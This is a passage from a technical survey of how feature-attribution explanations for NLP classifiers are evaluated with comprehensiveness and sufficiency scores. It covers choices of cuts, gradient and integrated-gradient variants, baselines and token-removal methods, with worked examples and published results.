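Some researchers avoid percentages by testing every possible cut. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, remove the top-ranked words one at a time until none are left. They include the untouched text as step 0 and divide by the number of steps. For a text of N words:

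comprehensiveness = 1/(N + 1) × Σ (l = 0 to N) [f(x) − f(x without its top l words)]

Here f is the classifier's confidence in the class under study. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) starts the same sum at l = 1 and divides by N. The l = 0 term is f(x) − f(x) = 0, so the two sums are equal and only the divisors differ. Zhou and Shah's score is therefore N/(N + 1) times Edin and colleagues' score.

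The same factor applies to sufficiency, although the two papers describe the procedure differently. Zhou and Shah start with an empty text and add the highest-ranked words first, while Edin and colleagues start with the full text and remove the lowest-ranked words first. Removing the i lowest-ranked words leaves the N − i highest-ranked ones, so both procedures produce the same shortened texts in opposite order. Zhou and Shah also count the full text, but this adds 0. The factor is exact only if both procedures treat omitted words in the same way, but in their experiments Zhou and Shah delete them, while Edin and colleagues usually replace them with a mask token.

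The factor cannot change which of two rankings scores better on a single text, but it can slightly change a dataset's average because it reduces the scores of short texts more. It is 0.83 for a 5-word text, the median length in one of the Yelp review samples that Edin and colleagues used, and 0.99 for a 132-word text, the median in their IMDB sample.

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) study how language models use a supplied passage to answer a question. For short passages, which average about 40 tokens, they test the top 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 tokens. For long passages of several hundred tokens, they test the top 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent. Their scores use differences in log-probability, so they are not on ERASER's scale.

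The table below shows the 20-token example with several sets of cuts. Every row except the one for Equation 3 divides by the number of cuts tested.

| Cuts | Comprehensiveness, A | Comprehensiveness, B | Sufficiency, A | Sufficiency, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 20, 50%, with 1% as one token | **0.40** | 0.38 | 0.20 | **0.12** |
| The same, with Equation 3's empty bin | **0.33** | 0.32 | 0.28 | **0.22** |
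| 1, 5, 10, 20, 50%, with 1% as no tokens | 0.36 | **0.38** | 0.24 | **0.22** |
| 5, 10, 20, 50%, or repeated sets skipped | 0.45 | **0.475** | 0.125 | **0.10** |
| One to five tokens | 0.50 | **0.52** | 0.10 | **0.08** |
| Every step from 1 to 20 | 0.65 | **0.655** | 0.06 | **0.055** |

The better score in each pair is in bold. B has better sufficiency in every row, but which attribution has better comprehensiveness depends on how the 1 per cent cut is handled. The scores vary much more between rows than between attributions. A's comprehensiveness ranges from 0.33 to 0.65, while the largest difference between A and B in any row is 0.025. If two papers use different cuts, comparing one paper's score for A with the other's score for B would mostly measure the difference in cuts.

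Testing every step removes the need to choose percentages, but it takes many more runs of the classifier. Edin and colleagues count N runs for a text of N tokens. A text of 512 tokens, the longest input that BERT accepts, therefore requires 512 shortened texts instead of five.

### How much each rank counts

The choice of cuts also determines how much each position in the ranking contributes to the average. If removing several tokens lowers the confidence by the sum of their individual effects, each token's effect is weighted in the average comprehensiveness by the share of cuts that remove it.

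For a text of 100 tokens, the weights are as follows.

| Position in the ranking | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50% | 5, 10, 20, 50% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5% | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5th | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 10th | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 20th | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 50th | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 100th | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Three of ERASER's five cuts fall within the first tenth of the ranking, so the average depends heavily on the highest-ranked tokens. If the average included every step, the weights would fall evenly from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Because its cuts are unevenly spaced, ERASER's average is not literally the area over a curve plotted against the share of text removed. An area would give the stretch from 20 to 50 per cent far more weight than the one from 1 to 5 per cent, because it is more than seven times as wide.

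Emphasising the top of the ranking may be reasonable, since users of an explanation usually look at only a few words. Sun and colleagues give this reason for concentrating on the top five tokens in their main evaluation. But cuts that stop at 5 per cent can undervalue an attribution when a text has many redundant cues. For example, a 700-token passage might state the answer in ten places, with several relevant words in each. The largest cut, 35 tokens, may leave some of these statements intact, in which case comprehensiveness would stay low even for a perfect ranking.

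With only a few cuts, the order of tokens within large parts of the ranking doesn't affect the score. In a 100-token text, ERASER's cuts give the same result whether a token is in 11th or 20th place, and the order of the bottom half never matters. But moving a token with an effect of 0.5 from 10th to 11th place lowers average comprehensiveness by 0.1.

Zhou and Shah point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the order of the tokens, not on the sizes of their attribution scores. An attribution that gives three words scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, as long as the software breaks the tie in the same order. The two metrics therefore cannot be used to determine whether one word mattered far more than the others or all three mattered about equally.

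### Text length

Percentages make cuts proportional to the length of the text, but the test still differs between short and long texts. Suppose the text in the example grows from 20 tokens to 100, and all the new tokens are irrelevant and at the bottom of both rankings, so each ranking keeps its order of c1, c2 and d. The 1 per cent cut is now exactly one token and the 5 per cent cut is five, so neither needs rounding. A leads B in average comprehensiveness by 0.60 to 0.56. At 200 tokens, the smallest cut contains two tokens, and B leads by 0.66 to 0.60. From 300 tokens on, every cut contains all three relevant tokens, and the two attributions tie at 0.70.

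In very long texts, even the smallest cut is large: one per cent of an average Evidence Inference article is about 48 tokens. ERASER's average does not depend on the order of those 48, although a reader would care a great deal about which ones came first. Annotators marked only about 1.3 per cent of these articles, so four of the five cuts remove at least three times as much text as people highlighted. In e-SNLI, where they marked 27 per cent, four of the five cuts remove less than people highlighted. Averaging over percentages thus answers only part of Zaman and Belinkov's objection to k_d, because the same percentages test different parts of what people would consider the rationale in the two datasets.

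Averaging over every step has a different problem with long texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that classifiers usually rely on a small share of a long text, so most steps remove tokens that have no effect. These steps dilute the average. In the example, every step after the third leaves comprehensiveness at 0.7. With 20 tokens, A's average over all steps is 0.65 and B's is 0.655. With 200 tokens, the averages are 0.695 and 0.6955, so the gap is a tenth as large. Sufficiency also shrinks towards 0, from 0.06 to 0.006 for A.

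Both attributions therefore seem nearly perfect on a long text, because they rank the few relevant tokens ahead of hundreds of irrelevant ones. The high scores are deserved, but they leave little room to show which attribution orders the relevant tokens better. Edin and colleagues hypothesize that this dilution is why rescaling the scores changed their results more on short texts than on long ones. The arithmetic holds whenever the relevant tokens are few and ranked near the top, but how often this happens with real classifiers is an empirical question.

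### Choosing k for each text

A fixed k doesn't account for differences between texts, since one review may contain a single decisive word and another may contain ten. Researchers have tried to solve this by choosing k for each text, using either the attribution scores or the classifier's response.

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) sets k for each sentence from its attribution scores. The method selects each token whose score is higher than those of both its neighbours and above the sentence's average, and k is the number of these peaks. Suppose a six-token sentence has scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, with an average of 0.28. The peaks are the second and fifth tokens, so k is 2. A standard top-2 rationale would instead contain the second and third tokens, which have the highest scores.

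They tested this on e-SNLI with DistilBERT, a small pretrained network, and six attribution methods. The average k was 4.5 for Partition SHAP, which measures the effects of removing groups of words, and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, a gradient method. Human annotators marked an average of 4 tokens. Using the peaks to choose k raised Gradient×Input's agreement with the other methods by 0.10 compared with a fixed k of 1, but by only 0.02 compared with a fixed k of 4. There was no improvement over fixed values above 5. The peaks were therefore most useful as a replacement for a fixed k well below the human average.

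Kamp and colleagues measured agreement between attribution methods, not comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Agreement tends to rise with k because larger selections from the same sentence must overlap more. The experiment shows that a comparison of attribution methods can depend on k, but it does not show that the selected peaks are closer to what the classifier used.

Selecting peaks could also cause problems for comprehensiveness. The rule never selects two neighbouring tokens, so it would select at most one word from "not bad". As in the earlier example, an explanation could then score higher just because the rule split the phrase.

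In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, a follow-up to their earlier study, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) found that attribution methods often select different words from the same phrase and agree more when compared by phrase. They also list fixed values of k used in earlier work, including 1, 2, 5, 10 and a quarter of the average text length. They propose a revised threshold for choosing peaks, partly because earlier rules did not explicitly handle negative attribution scores.

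Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose k separately for each text. They mask the top token, then the top two, and so on up to a cap, and keep the k that changes the classifier's output most from its output on the full text. The cap was 20 per cent of the text for three datasets and 10 per cent for Evidence Inference. To save time on long texts, they increased k in steps of 2 per cent of the text.

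The table compares rationales at the cap with rationales whose length the method set. The scores are for the best attribution method in each case, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both rescaled so that higher is better.

| Dataset | Average length | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review snippets) | 20% → 16% | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| AG (news articles) | 20% → 16% | 0.28 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
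| MultiRC | 20% → 15% | 0.42 → 0.46 | 0.12 → 0.11 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% → 7% | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.43 → 0.37 |

The rationales became shorter, and comprehensiveness rose on two datasets and fell slightly on the other two. The gains are weak evidence of greater faithfulness, because the method chooses the rationale length that changes the output most when masked, and comprehensiveness measures almost the same thing. Comprehensiveness could fall even though the search included the cap, because the search maximises a distance between whole output distributions, which need not peak at the same length as comprehensiveness. Sufficiency, which the search did not use, fell on all four datasets. Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute this to the shorter rationales.

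One of their examples shows why a fixed percentage can fail on a short text. For the review "It's just incredibly dull", a rationale limited to 20 per cent of the text contained only "incredibly". With a cap of 40 per cent, their method selected "incredibly dull". It could also choose between attribution methods, so the higher cap may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Varying k by text helps when deciding what to show a reader, but it makes attribution methods harder to compare, because the method with longer rationales has an advantage. For a fair comparison, both methods need the same k on each text, though k can differ between texts.

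### What to report with the scores

A reader can interpret a published score only if the paper makes clear which tokens were removed or kept at each cut. At a minimum, it should give:

- the values of k, and whether they are counts or percentages
- the unit, since one word can become several tokens and the split differs between classifiers
- the rounding rule, and what happens to empty or repeated sets
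- the divisor, and whether the average includes an empty rationale
- how the software orders tokens with equal attribution scores
- the lengths of the texts and, if k varies, the average length of each method's rationales.

A random ranking is a useful baseline because it shows how much confidence the classifier loses when the same fractions of tokens are removed at random. DeYoung and colleagues report one for every dataset, averaged over ten runs.

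Papers should publish the scores at each cut as well as their average. In the 20-token example, A leads by 0.2 with one token, B leads by 0.3 with two, and the attributions are equal from three tokens on. From the averages alone, 0.40 for A and 0.38 for B, a reader would see only that A scores slightly better. Readers can also use the separate scores to recompute the average with a different rounding rule or divisor.

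## Applying the scores to gradient attributions

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency require a ranking of tokens. A gradient gives a list of numbers for each token, so researchers have to reduce each list to a single score before they can rank the tokens. The common methods of reduction can rank the same tokens differently.

For one text, the full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the classifier and note the predicted class.
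2. Differentiate the output for that class with respect to each token's embedding. The result is a vector for each token, with one entry for each number in the embedding.
3. Reduce each vector to a single score.
4. Sort the tokens by score and take the top k as the rationale.
5. Compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for this rationale.

### Three kinds of gradient attribution

Let F be the classifier's output for the predicted class, e_i the embedding of token i, and e_id the number in position d of that embedding. The plain gradient for token i is the vector

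g_i = ∂F/∂e_i

Each entry is the rate at which F changes as one number in the embedding changes. A common way to turn the vector into a score is to take its length, known as the L2 norm:

score_i = √(Σ_d g_id²)

Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

score_i = Σ_d g_id × e_id

If F were linear, this would be exactly the fall in F when an embedding of zeros replaces the token.

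Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a path instead of using only its value at the actual text. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline b, an input meant to carry no information, to the text's embeddings e:

score_i = Σ_d (e_id − b_id) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(e − b))/∂e_id dα

The input is the baseline at α = 0 and the full text at α = 1. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the path, often between 50 and 300 of them. With an exact integral, the scores of all tokens add up to F at the text minus F at the baseline, a property called completeness. IG scores therefore explain the difference in F between the text and the baseline, which depends on the baseline chosen.

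Text has no obvious equivalent of the all-black picture, the natural baseline for images. Researchers have used embeddings of zeros, the average embedding, the pad token that fills out short texts, and the mask token that replaces hidden words during training. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) argues for the mask token because the pad token's embedding is untrained and might be close to a real word, whereas training should leave the mask token about equally close to every word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) compares the model's output on the two baselines, since the usual advice is to choose one with an output near zero. For a sequence of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with pad tokens. For a single token, both gave about 1.4.

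### Support and opposition

A signed sum can distinguish a token that supports the prediction from one that opposes it, but a norm cannot, because it is never negative. This difference matters in an invented three-token review, "great but slow". Each token's embedding has two numbers, and the confidence in "positive" is 0.5 plus a tenth of the sum of all the numbers present.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient × embedding | L2 norm | Signed sum |
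|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (2, 1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| but | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.07 | 0 |
| slow | (−3, 1) | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | −0.2 |

The classifier predicts "positive" with a confidence of 0.6. Its gradient is (0.1, 0.1) for every token, so plain gradients score all three tokens equally. They measure how sensitive the output is at each position, not how much the word there contributes. Gradient times input separates the tokens, but their order depends on how each token's two products are combined into one score.

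| Ranking rule | Order | Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | Sufficiency, k = 1 | Comprehensiveness, k = 2 | Sufficiency, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | slow, great, but | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Absolute value of the sum | great, slow, but | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Signed sum | great, but, slow | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The norm ranks "slow" first. Removing that token raises the confidence from 0.6 to 0.8, so comprehensiveness is −0.2. With two tokens, the signed sum scores best because its rationale leaves out "slow" and includes "but", which has no effect on the classifier. This rationale is a less accurate account of what influenced the confidence, but both metrics give better scores to rationales that omit counterevidence.

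All of these reductions appear in published work. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists the L2 norm, the signed sum of the plain gradient, and gradient times input as common options. *GlobEnc* (2022) takes the L2 norm of the products, as in the first row of the table above. Zaman and Belinkov average the absolute values of the plain gradient's entries, while Chan and colleagues treat the mean and the L2 norm as separate versions of both plain gradients and IG. The signed mean of a plain gradient is hard to interpret as support because it describes the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same amount, which does not correspond to adding or removing the word.

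Some researchers deliberately discard the sign of an attribution. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) does so because a strong negative influence also marks an important token, and because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel when summed. Discarding the sign suits a reader who wants to know every token that moved the output, but it fits ERASER's scores badly. As *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) notes in a study of dementia detection, if attributions are faithful, masking tokens with positive scores should lower the probability. Masking tokens with negative scores should raise it.

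Ranking words by absolute attribution score makes more sense if the change in output is also taken as an absolute value. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) does both. In the example, removing "slow" would then score 0.2 instead of −0.2. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) combines an absolute ranking with ERASER's signed differences, so a token that opposes the prediction can enter the rationale and worsen its scores.

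Another option, which ferret offers as a setting, is to keep only tokens with positive scores, but this can shorten the rationale considerably. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that about half of 2.44 million token scores from IG were negative, and that the largest negative scores belonged mostly to punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". With scores like these, a positive-only rule could run out of tokens before reaching ERASER's 50 per cent cut. Ranking by absolute value could instead put commas and full stops near the top.

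### Outputs, word pieces and special tokens

Gradient attributions can be computed from the predicted class's probability or from its logit, the raw number that the classifier converts into a probability. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) counts six versions of the plain gradient, combining these two outputs with three ways of reducing the gradient vector to a single score. It reports no known earlier measurement of the effect of choosing one output over the other.

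If a classifier computes the probability p from a single logit z with the sigmoid function, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z. This factor is positive and the same for every token in the text, so using p instead of z doesn't change how plain gradients or gradient times input rank the tokens. For integrated gradients (IG), the factor varies along the integration path, so the choice can change the ranking.

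When a classifier has a separate logit for each class, a token's effect on one logit can differ from its effect on the probabilities. Suppose one token raises the "positive" and "negative" logits by 2 each, and another raises only the "positive" logit, by 1. The first token ranks higher by its effect on the "positive" logit, but it doesn't change the probabilities, which depend on the difference between the logits. ERASER's scores measure changes in probability, so attributions based on one logit can score worse.

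Many words consist of several tokens, which researchers can rank separately or merge. Aghababaei and colleagues add the tokens' scores when preparing attributions for display. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest token score when comparing attributions with human highlights. If a word has three tokens with scores of 0.2 each, its total is 0.6 and its maximum is 0.2, so adding the scores ranks it above a one-token word with a score of 0.3, while taking the maximum ranks it below.

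Without merging, the cutoff can split a word. In a film-review example from Enguehard, the top fifth of tokens includes only "gr" from "greasiest" under IG, and only "ea" under another method. Deleting either piece leaves an oddly spelled fragment, which may partly explain the change in confidence.

BERT-style models also add markers at the start and end of a text. These markers have embeddings and gradients, so they can displace words in the ranking. ferret can exclude them from both the attribution and the test. Aghababaei and colleagues use the same marker embeddings in the baseline as in the text, which gives the markers an IG score of zero. Sinha Roy and Kundu never mask the separator between a question and its passage, because the model needs it to distinguish them.

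### Only the order matters

Zhou and Shah point out that both metrics ignore the sizes of the attribution scores. If two attributions rank the tokens of a text in the same order, their top k tokens are the same for every k. The rationale only determines which shortened text the classifier receives, and the result then depends only on the classifier's outputs for the full and shortened texts, as Shanklin and colleagues state formally for comprehensiveness. Both attributions therefore get the same result at every k, and the same average over any set of k values. For example, scores of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) for the same three tokens get the same results if the software breaks ties the same way, though at most one set can be right about the classifier.

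The same argument applies to any change to the attribution scores that preserves their order. For example, multiplying every IG score by ten breaks completeness, since the scores no longer add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency stay the same. These two metrics therefore can't be used to test for completeness, which is often given as a reason for using IG.

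Experiments with the number of points on the IG path fit this result. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren increased the number from 10 to 300 for DistilBERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The completeness error fell from 8.1 to 0.7 per cent, but the log-odds score, which also depends only on order, got slightly worse, going from −0.98 to −0.94. Aghababaei and colleagues found that the comprehensiveness and sufficiency curves were almost identical with 50 or more points. More accurate attributions had little effect, presumably because they seldom changed which tokens ranked highest.

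The result assumes that the rationale consists of the k highest-scoring tokens. ferret can also select every token whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, and multiplying the scores by ten could then enlarge the rationale. Soft erasure depends directly on the scores' magnitudes because it partly blanks tokens in proportion to their scores.

### A small change and a deleted word

Comprehensiveness measures how a classifier's output changes when whole words are removed. Even for a single word, this change can differ greatly from an estimate based on the gradient, because a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change to an embedding.

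Let t be the strength of one word in the input, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). Suppose the classifier's confidence rises steadily from 0.5 at t = 0 to 0.9 at t = 0.5, then stays at 0.9. The curve is flat at t = 1, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, and any word with even a slight slope would rank higher. Yet deleting the word lowers the confidence by 0.4, perhaps more than deleting any other word would. Integrated gradients (IG), with the absent word as its baseline, adds up the gradients from t = 0 to t = 1, including those on the steep part of the curve, and gives the correct score of 0.4.

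The gradient is still correct here, because weakening the word slightly would not change the classifier's output. A low comprehensiveness score for a gradient attribution can therefore mean that the ranking is poor, or that the gradient measures the effect of small changes while the test measures that of large ones.

Deletion also changes more than one embedding, because it shifts later words to new positions and a top-k test removes several words together. Plain gradients measure the effect of each word with all the others held fixed, so they contain no information about two words that matter only jointly or that can replace each other.

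### ERASER's baseline results

The table below gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores from ERASER's comparison of attention weights, gradients and LIME, with random token scores as a baseline. The classifier combined BERT with an LSTM, and each value in the table is an average over ERASER's cuts.

| Dataset | Attribution | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
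|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| | LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| | Gradient | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| | LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| | Random | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | Gradient | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| | LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Gradients did better than random scores on comprehensiveness in all three datasets, but their sufficiency was much better than random only for film reviews. On e-SNLI, their comprehensiveness was more than double the random figure, 0.180 against 0.081, while their sufficiency was only slightly better, 0.472 against 0.487. On FEVER, their sufficiency was worse than random. If DeYoung and colleagues had used sufficiency alone, they would have judged gradients much less favourably.

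LIME did best on both scores in all three datasets, often by a wide margin. It has an advantage in this test because LIME and both scores rely on running the classifier on altered copies of the text, whereas gradients use only the intact text. The results show that LIME predicts the effects of removing words better than plain gradients do, but not that it better describes how the classifier handles the full text.

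### Integrated gradients for text

ERASER's table contains no path method, but later researchers developed several versions of IG for text and judged them by these scores. One reason was that points on a straight line between a word and the baseline may not resemble any word. Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG), by Sanyal and Ren, replaces the line with a path through points close to real words. They used a pad-token baseline and a single cutoff of k = 20 per cent. For DistilBERT on SST-2, IG had a comprehensiveness of 0.248 and a sufficiency of 0.275. The better-scoring of two versions of DIG had a comprehensiveness of 0.310 and a sufficiency of 0.237.

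Sanyal and Ren tested three models on three sets of film reviews and report that DIG outperformed the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. DIG did not lead on every score, however. For BERT on IMDB, gradient times input had a sufficiency of 0.231, better than DIG's 0.240. The results also depended on k. For DistilBERT on SST-2, IG and DIG were level at the top 5 per cent, and DIG's lead grew as k increased. Enguehard puts the average SST-2 sentence at about 25 words, so 5 per cent is roughly one word. A test of only the top word would therefore have missed DIG's advantage in choosing the next few.

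Enguehard objected to IG for a different reason: it moves all the words from the baseline to their real embeddings together, so the intermediate inputs can differ in meaning from the original sentence. Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG) moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves every other word unchanged. Enguehard kept the cut at 20 per cent and ran every path method with both pad and mask baselines. The SST-2 results were as follows.

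| Model | Method | Comprehensiveness, pad | Comprehensiveness, mask | Sufficiency, pad | Sufficiency, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | IG | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.273 | 0.151 |
| | DIG | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.237 | 0.167 |
| | SIG | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| RoBERTa | IG | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.315 | 0.226 |
| | DIG | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.287 | 0.278 |
| | SIG | 0.398 | 0.440 | 0.244 | 0.216 |
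| BERT | IG | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.398 | 0.352 |
| | DIG | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.374 | 0.345 |
| | SIG | 0.393 | 0.392 | 0.331 | 0.312 |

Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, DIG has better comprehensiveness than IG when the baseline is the pad token, but worse when it is the mask token. For DistilBERT on SST-2, switching from the pad token to the mask token raises IG's comprehensiveness by 0.19, about three times DIG's lead with the pad token. The test seems to have stayed the same, since gradient times input, which has no baseline, scored 0.112 for DistilBERT in both sets of results. Enguehard concludes that the gaps between word embeddings matter less than Sanyal and Ren supposed.

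SIG has the best scores in most of the combinations. One exception is RoBERTa on IMDB with the mask token, where IG's comprehensiveness was 0.441 and SIG's was 0.404. SIG's definition partly explains its success. Enguehard shows that, before the final rescaling, a word's SIG score equals F for the full text minus F for the text with that word masked. If F is the classifier's confidence and the experimenter removes words by masking, this difference is the comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale, so SIG uses gradients to compute the result of an erasure test, up to numerical error.

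Another weakness of SIG is that it tests one word at a time. In the earlier review with "great" and "superb", masking either word alone changes nothing, so SIG scores both 0. IG fades both words together and, if the classifier treats them alike, gives each word half of the total 0.4 drop. For that text, IG would find the rationale with the higher comprehensiveness.

SIG does not keep IG's completeness over the whole text. For BERT on SST-2, the gap between the sum of the scores and the difference in output was 4.82 for SIG and 0.304 for IG. SIG still scored better on both metrics, which is possible because they depend only on how the scores rank the words. SIG is also slow because it needs a separate path for every word. Explaining 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days for BERT on a single graphics card. Using fewer points on each path reduces the time. With 10 points per word, SIG had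 a comprehensiveness of 0.373 on SST-2, against 0.352 for IG with 250 points and about the same amount of computation.

Sinha Roy and Kundu proposed another variant, UDIG, which spaces its points evenly along the straight line, moves each one near a real word, and uses the mask token as its baseline. For DistilBERT on SST-2 at k = 20 per cent, UDIG scored 0.389 on comprehensiveness and 0.165 on sufficiency, compared with 0.248 and 0.275 for IG. Those IG figures are identical to the ones Sanyal and Ren obtained with the pad token. Enguehard's results for ordinary IG with the mask token, 0.445 and 0.151, are better than UDIG's on both scores. These results come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the change of baseline could account for the whole improvement.

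### Results from 2025 and 2026

The mask token has not been the better baseline in every setting. Aghababaei and colleagues applied IG to a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They tested tweets, sentences from film reviews, personal stories and very short snippets, and varied the share of words removed. Of the four baselines they tried, the mask token consistently had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency, though the differences were small. They chose a baseline of zeros. Enguehard also used RoBERTa and saw a large gain from the mask token, so the type of network alone cannot explain the conflict. The two studies differed in the model's task and in their use of absolute values in the ranking and the scores.

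SIG lost its lead in the same study, where it improved on IG only in comprehensiveness and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. On the snippets, SIG took 4.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 seconds for IG.

Researchers also disagree about whether the path is sound. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that IG with a zero baseline distorts attributions for large language models because part of the path lies outside the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the zero baseline by using the mask token in a model trained to fill in masked words. Training on whole tokens covers both ends of this path many times, but not the blends between them.

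IG does not always outperform the simpler gradient times input. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares them on 500 texts per setting using DiffID, a related score based on inserting and deleting tokens, for which higher is better. IG scored higher for DistilBERT on SST-2 (0.272 vs. 0.238), but gradient times input scored higher for BERT-large on IMDb (0.195 vs. 0.162).

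Eggen and colleagues tested two methods that use gradients of the output with respect to the attention weights instead of the token embeddings. Grad-SAM sets negative gradients to zero and multiplies the rest by the attention weights. Their own method, Shapley-Grad-Att-CLS, uses the same products but counts only attention from the [CLS] token, whose final state feeds the classifier. They compared both with SHAP, which estimates each token's contribution by masking many combinations of tokens. They used versions of BERT and cutoffs of 0, 10, 20 and 50 per cent.

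| Method | SST-2, comprehensiveness | SST-2, sufficiency | IMDb, comprehensiveness | IMDb, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.191 | 0.115 | 0.229 |
| Shapley-Grad-Att-CLS | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 |

These numbers are comparable only with each other, because the published formula divides the sum over four cuts by five. The new method's gain over Grad-SAM must come from the choice of which attention weights to count, because the Shapley calculation in its name doesn't change the order of the tokens. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation only rescales the original values in this case. On SST-2, the new method and SHAP are too close to separate given the uncertainty in the estimates. On IMDb, the new method is clearly better on comprehensiveness, and SHAP is clearly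 better on sufficiency.

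## How tokens are removed, and inputs the model has never seen

Both scores need a text with some of its tokens missing, but a classifier has no natural input for a missing word. The experimenter has to either delete the tokens or replace them with something else. DeYoung and colleagues deleted them, and later researchers have tried several other methods. The choice affects the scores, and most of the methods produce text unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

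### Ways to remove a token

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the example phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the rationale. To test the rationale's sufficiency, the experimenter removes the other three words. The table shows the result under six methods, with invented words in the last row.

| Method | What the classifier receives | Effect on the remaining words |
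|---|---|---|
| Deletion | gorgeous seductive | They become neighbours and change position |
| Mask token | (mask) gorgeous (mask) seductive (mask) | They keep their positions |
| Padding or unknown token | (pad) gorgeous (pad) seductive (pad) | They keep their positions beside a filler with another purpose |
| Zero embedding | Five positions, three of them all zeros | They keep their positions beside vectors that match no word |
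| Attention masking | Five words, three of them hidden | They keep their positions but cannot draw on the hidden words |
| Infilling | the gorgeous old seductive film | They keep their positions, but the new words may add evidence |

Deletion can create phrases that were not in the text. Deleting "a bad film, but" from "not a bad film, but good fun" leaves "not good fun". The other methods would keep "not" and "good" apart.

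BERT-style models are pretrained with the mask token, but usually with only 12 or 15 per cent of the tokens masked, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar note in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023). An erasure test may mask nearly all of them. The paper adds that a model is likely to lose what it learned about the mask token during fine-tuning for classification, because the token no longer appears in the training inputs.

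Attention masking stops the other words from attending to a removed word. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this method because deletion shifts the positions of the remaining words and requires splitting the text into tokens again.

In infilling, a language model proposes replacement words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages the classifier's predictions over ten filled-in versions of each text. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022), a study of hate-speech detection, compares infilling with mask tokens for two related measures. The two methods gave different values but the same overall trends.

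The effect of a removal method also depends on the classifier's design. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) reports that when every token was masked, a classifier that averages all token outputs did not give the classes equal probabilities. The researchers had to add a correction, which classifiers that use only the [CLS] token's output did not need.

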